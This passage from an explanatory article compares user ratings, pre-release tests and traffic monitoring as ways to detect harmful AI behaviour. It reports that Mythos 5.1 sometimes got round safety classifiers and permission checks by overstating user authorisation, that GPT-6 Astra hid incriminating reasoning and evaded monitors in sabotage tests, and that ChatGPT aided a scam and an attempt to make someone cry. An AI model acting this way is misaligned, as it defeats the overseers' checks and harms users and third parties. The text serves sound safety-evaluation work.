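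Testing an unreleased agent on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so agents need an extra safeguard. For its coding agents, OpenAI has another language model simulate the response to each command, using a copy of the code and records of past commands. At first, a model that tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the full set of aids, that rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A test like this might show whether an agent is willing to delete a storage volume, without putting a real database at risk.

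### Traffic monitoring

Traffic monitoring is a third source of evidence. Like ratings, it covers real use after release, but it doesn't depend on users noticing a fault or objecting to it. For example, *Who's in Charge?* classified 1.5 million Claude conversations and flagged many that users had reason to enjoy.

Monitoring also catches misbehaviour that helps the user. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and reports that, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic says the model was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, so a user whose task succeeded would have had little reason to give a thumbs-down.

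Some monitoring still depends partly on the user's reaction. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had language models look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT had contributed. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's written principles. In one, the user's request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, so the user lost data. In others, the language models found faults that the user apparently had not noticed.

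Two of Sheahan's examples involved harm to someone other than the user. ChatGPT helped one user try to make a girl cry, and polished another user's request for a gift card in what looked like a romance scam. The method found both conversations because the users seemed distressed, which Sheahan calls fortunate in the scam case. This search would probably have missed a cheerful scammer, though a search that checked every conversation for scams would not have.

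A monitor can act faster than a person reading complaints. OpenAI now monitors all public use of GPT-6 Astra in which the model uses tools, which it says takes significant computing power. The internal version of the monitor can page staff, who can then stop the model. Paging staff would still be too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in nine seconds, unless the system holds the action until a check is complete.

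Classifiers also make mistakes. Anthropic set the automatic safeguards on Fable 5.1 cautiously, knowing that they would block some harmless requests. When a problem is rare, small differences in method can noticeably change the estimate of how common it is, as OpenAI found when it estimated how many conversations showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. An apparent rise in harm may therefore come from a new version of the classifier.

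More capable models tend to be better at monitoring other models, but they may also be harder to monitor. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 judged the severity of misbehaviour more accurately than OpenAI's older o1 and o3 models. GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI found this mostly in tests that encouraged evasion, and its other tests suggest that Astra breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor.

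Monitoring intrudes on privacy more than ratings do. Someone who clicks thumbs-down chooses to send a conversation to the developer, whereas monitoring covers people who made no such choice. Restrictions that protect privacy also limit what monitoring can detect. *Who's in Charge?* could analyse only single conversations, so it couldn't follow one person's growing reliance on Claude over several months. A developer also can't monitor a model that people run on their own computers, or see what a user does after closing the chat.

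### Which source suits which harm

The table compares the three sources for seven kinds of harm. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, because no study has tested all three sources on the same faults.

| Harm | User ratings | Tests before release | Traffic monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible malfunction | Good if common | Fair | Good |
| Confident factual error | Poor | Good on subjects the tests cover | Fair |
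| Flattery and delusion | Misleading | Fair | Good |
| Dangerous help the user wanted | Misleading | Good for known dangers | Good |
| Harm to third parties | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Slow dependence | Poor | Poor | Fair if it can link a user's conversations |
| Rare catastrophe | Too late | Fair for foreseen dangers | Fair if it can block actions |

Tests before release rate only "fair" at detecting visible malfunctions because some malfunctions begin after release. For example, testing the model beforehand would not have found Anthropic's server fault of August 2025.

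Monitoring is only "fair" for factual errors because an answer with the wrong methotrexate dose looks like any other medical answer. A monitoring model that has learned the same wrong dose would approve it. One that can consult a drug reference is much more likely to catch the error, but checking every factual statement in billions of responses would be expensive.

A tester looking for flattery and delusion can easily check whether a model praises a bad business plan, but can't easily reproduce three weeks of a user and a model encouraging each other. Monitoring covers the real conversation, as when Steven Adler ran classifiers on Brooks's. The "good" for monitoring assumes that the classifiers are accurate and that the developer acts on what they flag.

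When testing for harm to third parties, a tester can write the other person's side of the story, such as a tenant's or a brother's, and grade the response knowing both sides. A monitor usually has only the user's account. It can detect a scam or a threat, but may not be able to determine whether a partner the user describes as abusive really is.

Tests before release are poor at detecting dependence that takes months to develop, because few developers would wait that long to release a model. OpenAI's emotional reliance tests can find responses that encourage dependence, but they can't predict how many users will become dependent.

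Tests are better than ratings for assessing the risk of rare catastrophes, even though the rule of three requires many clean trials. Testers can check whether a model is capable of causing a catastrophe without waiting for one to occur by chance. OpenAI's tests found that GPT-6 Astra could discover unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them with little human help, and the company strengthened its safeguards before release. A thumbs-down could not have given that warning, because it would have come after the first serious misuse.

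### Learning from release or blocking it

The best argument for learning from release is that people use chatbots in ways nobody thought to test. Sheahan argues that some unknown faults inevitably appear only when the public uses a model, and OpenAI says much the same about subtle changes in tone. Blocking a release has costs too. If the current model gives 5,000 harmful responses a day and its replacement would give 3,000, each day that a mistaken test result delays the replacement leads to 2,000 extra harmful responses. (The figures are invented.)

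The argument for blocking a release is that the developer would otherwise learn from harm to the first people affected, most of whom never agreed to take part in an experiment. The developer also learns little from a release if it relies on a measure that misses the harm, as user ratings miss the harm done by flattery.

The value of ratings therefore depends largely on how much a developer can learn only by releasing a model. The calculator-hacking result suggests that developers can find some unforeseen faults before release, because the simulation found one without exposing anyone to it. But the simulation used prompts from people who had used an earlier model, so it would not show what people will do with a new ability, such as a tool that lets a chatbot make payments.

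Developers can reasonably wait until after release to learn about faults that users will notice and that can be fixed, such as an irritating tone, unnecessary refusals or badly formatted tables. They have good reason to block a release when a test shows a severe or irreversible harm, or one that users are likely to enjoy, even if the evidence is less certain than an A/B result. A serious but uncertain warning can justify a short delay for more targeted tests. In the dosing example, a developer could have checked the warning in an afternoon by running 300 more questions.

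### Turning a rated failure into a test

Ratings and tests also work together, because a developer can turn one good report into a permanent check. Suppose a pharmacist gives the methotrexate answer a thumbs-down and writes that the dose is weekly. The developer could then take these steps:

1. Confirm the error with an independent expert and remove anything that identifies the user.
2. Write down what a correct answer must contain, and which errors make it fail.
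3. Write many versions of the question, including brand names, spelling mistakes, other drugs that patients take weekly, and questions that come late in a long conversation.
4. Run each version several times, since a model that answers correctly once may be wrong on the next attempt.
5. Correct the model, but keep some versions out of its training, so that a pass shows more than memorised answers.
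6. Run the test on every later candidate and block any that fails.

OpenAI checks that GPT-6 Astra resists attack methods that worked in earlier rounds of testing. For half of the prompts in its fixed attack tests, it used an attacker that had played no part in training.

The third step matters most because a test that repeats only the pharmacist's wording would protect few patients. If the model answered 300 varied questions without a failure, testers could be 95% confident that its failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%. If patients ask a million such questions a year, the model could still give up to 10,000 wrong answers, so a harm this serious would justify a much larger test or a separate dose check on every reply.

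Developers need to draw the failures in their test sets from more than one source. A test set built only from user complaints would contain few flattering replies, because users rarely complain about them. Developers have to use monitoring, expert trials and red teaming to find the failures that users liked.
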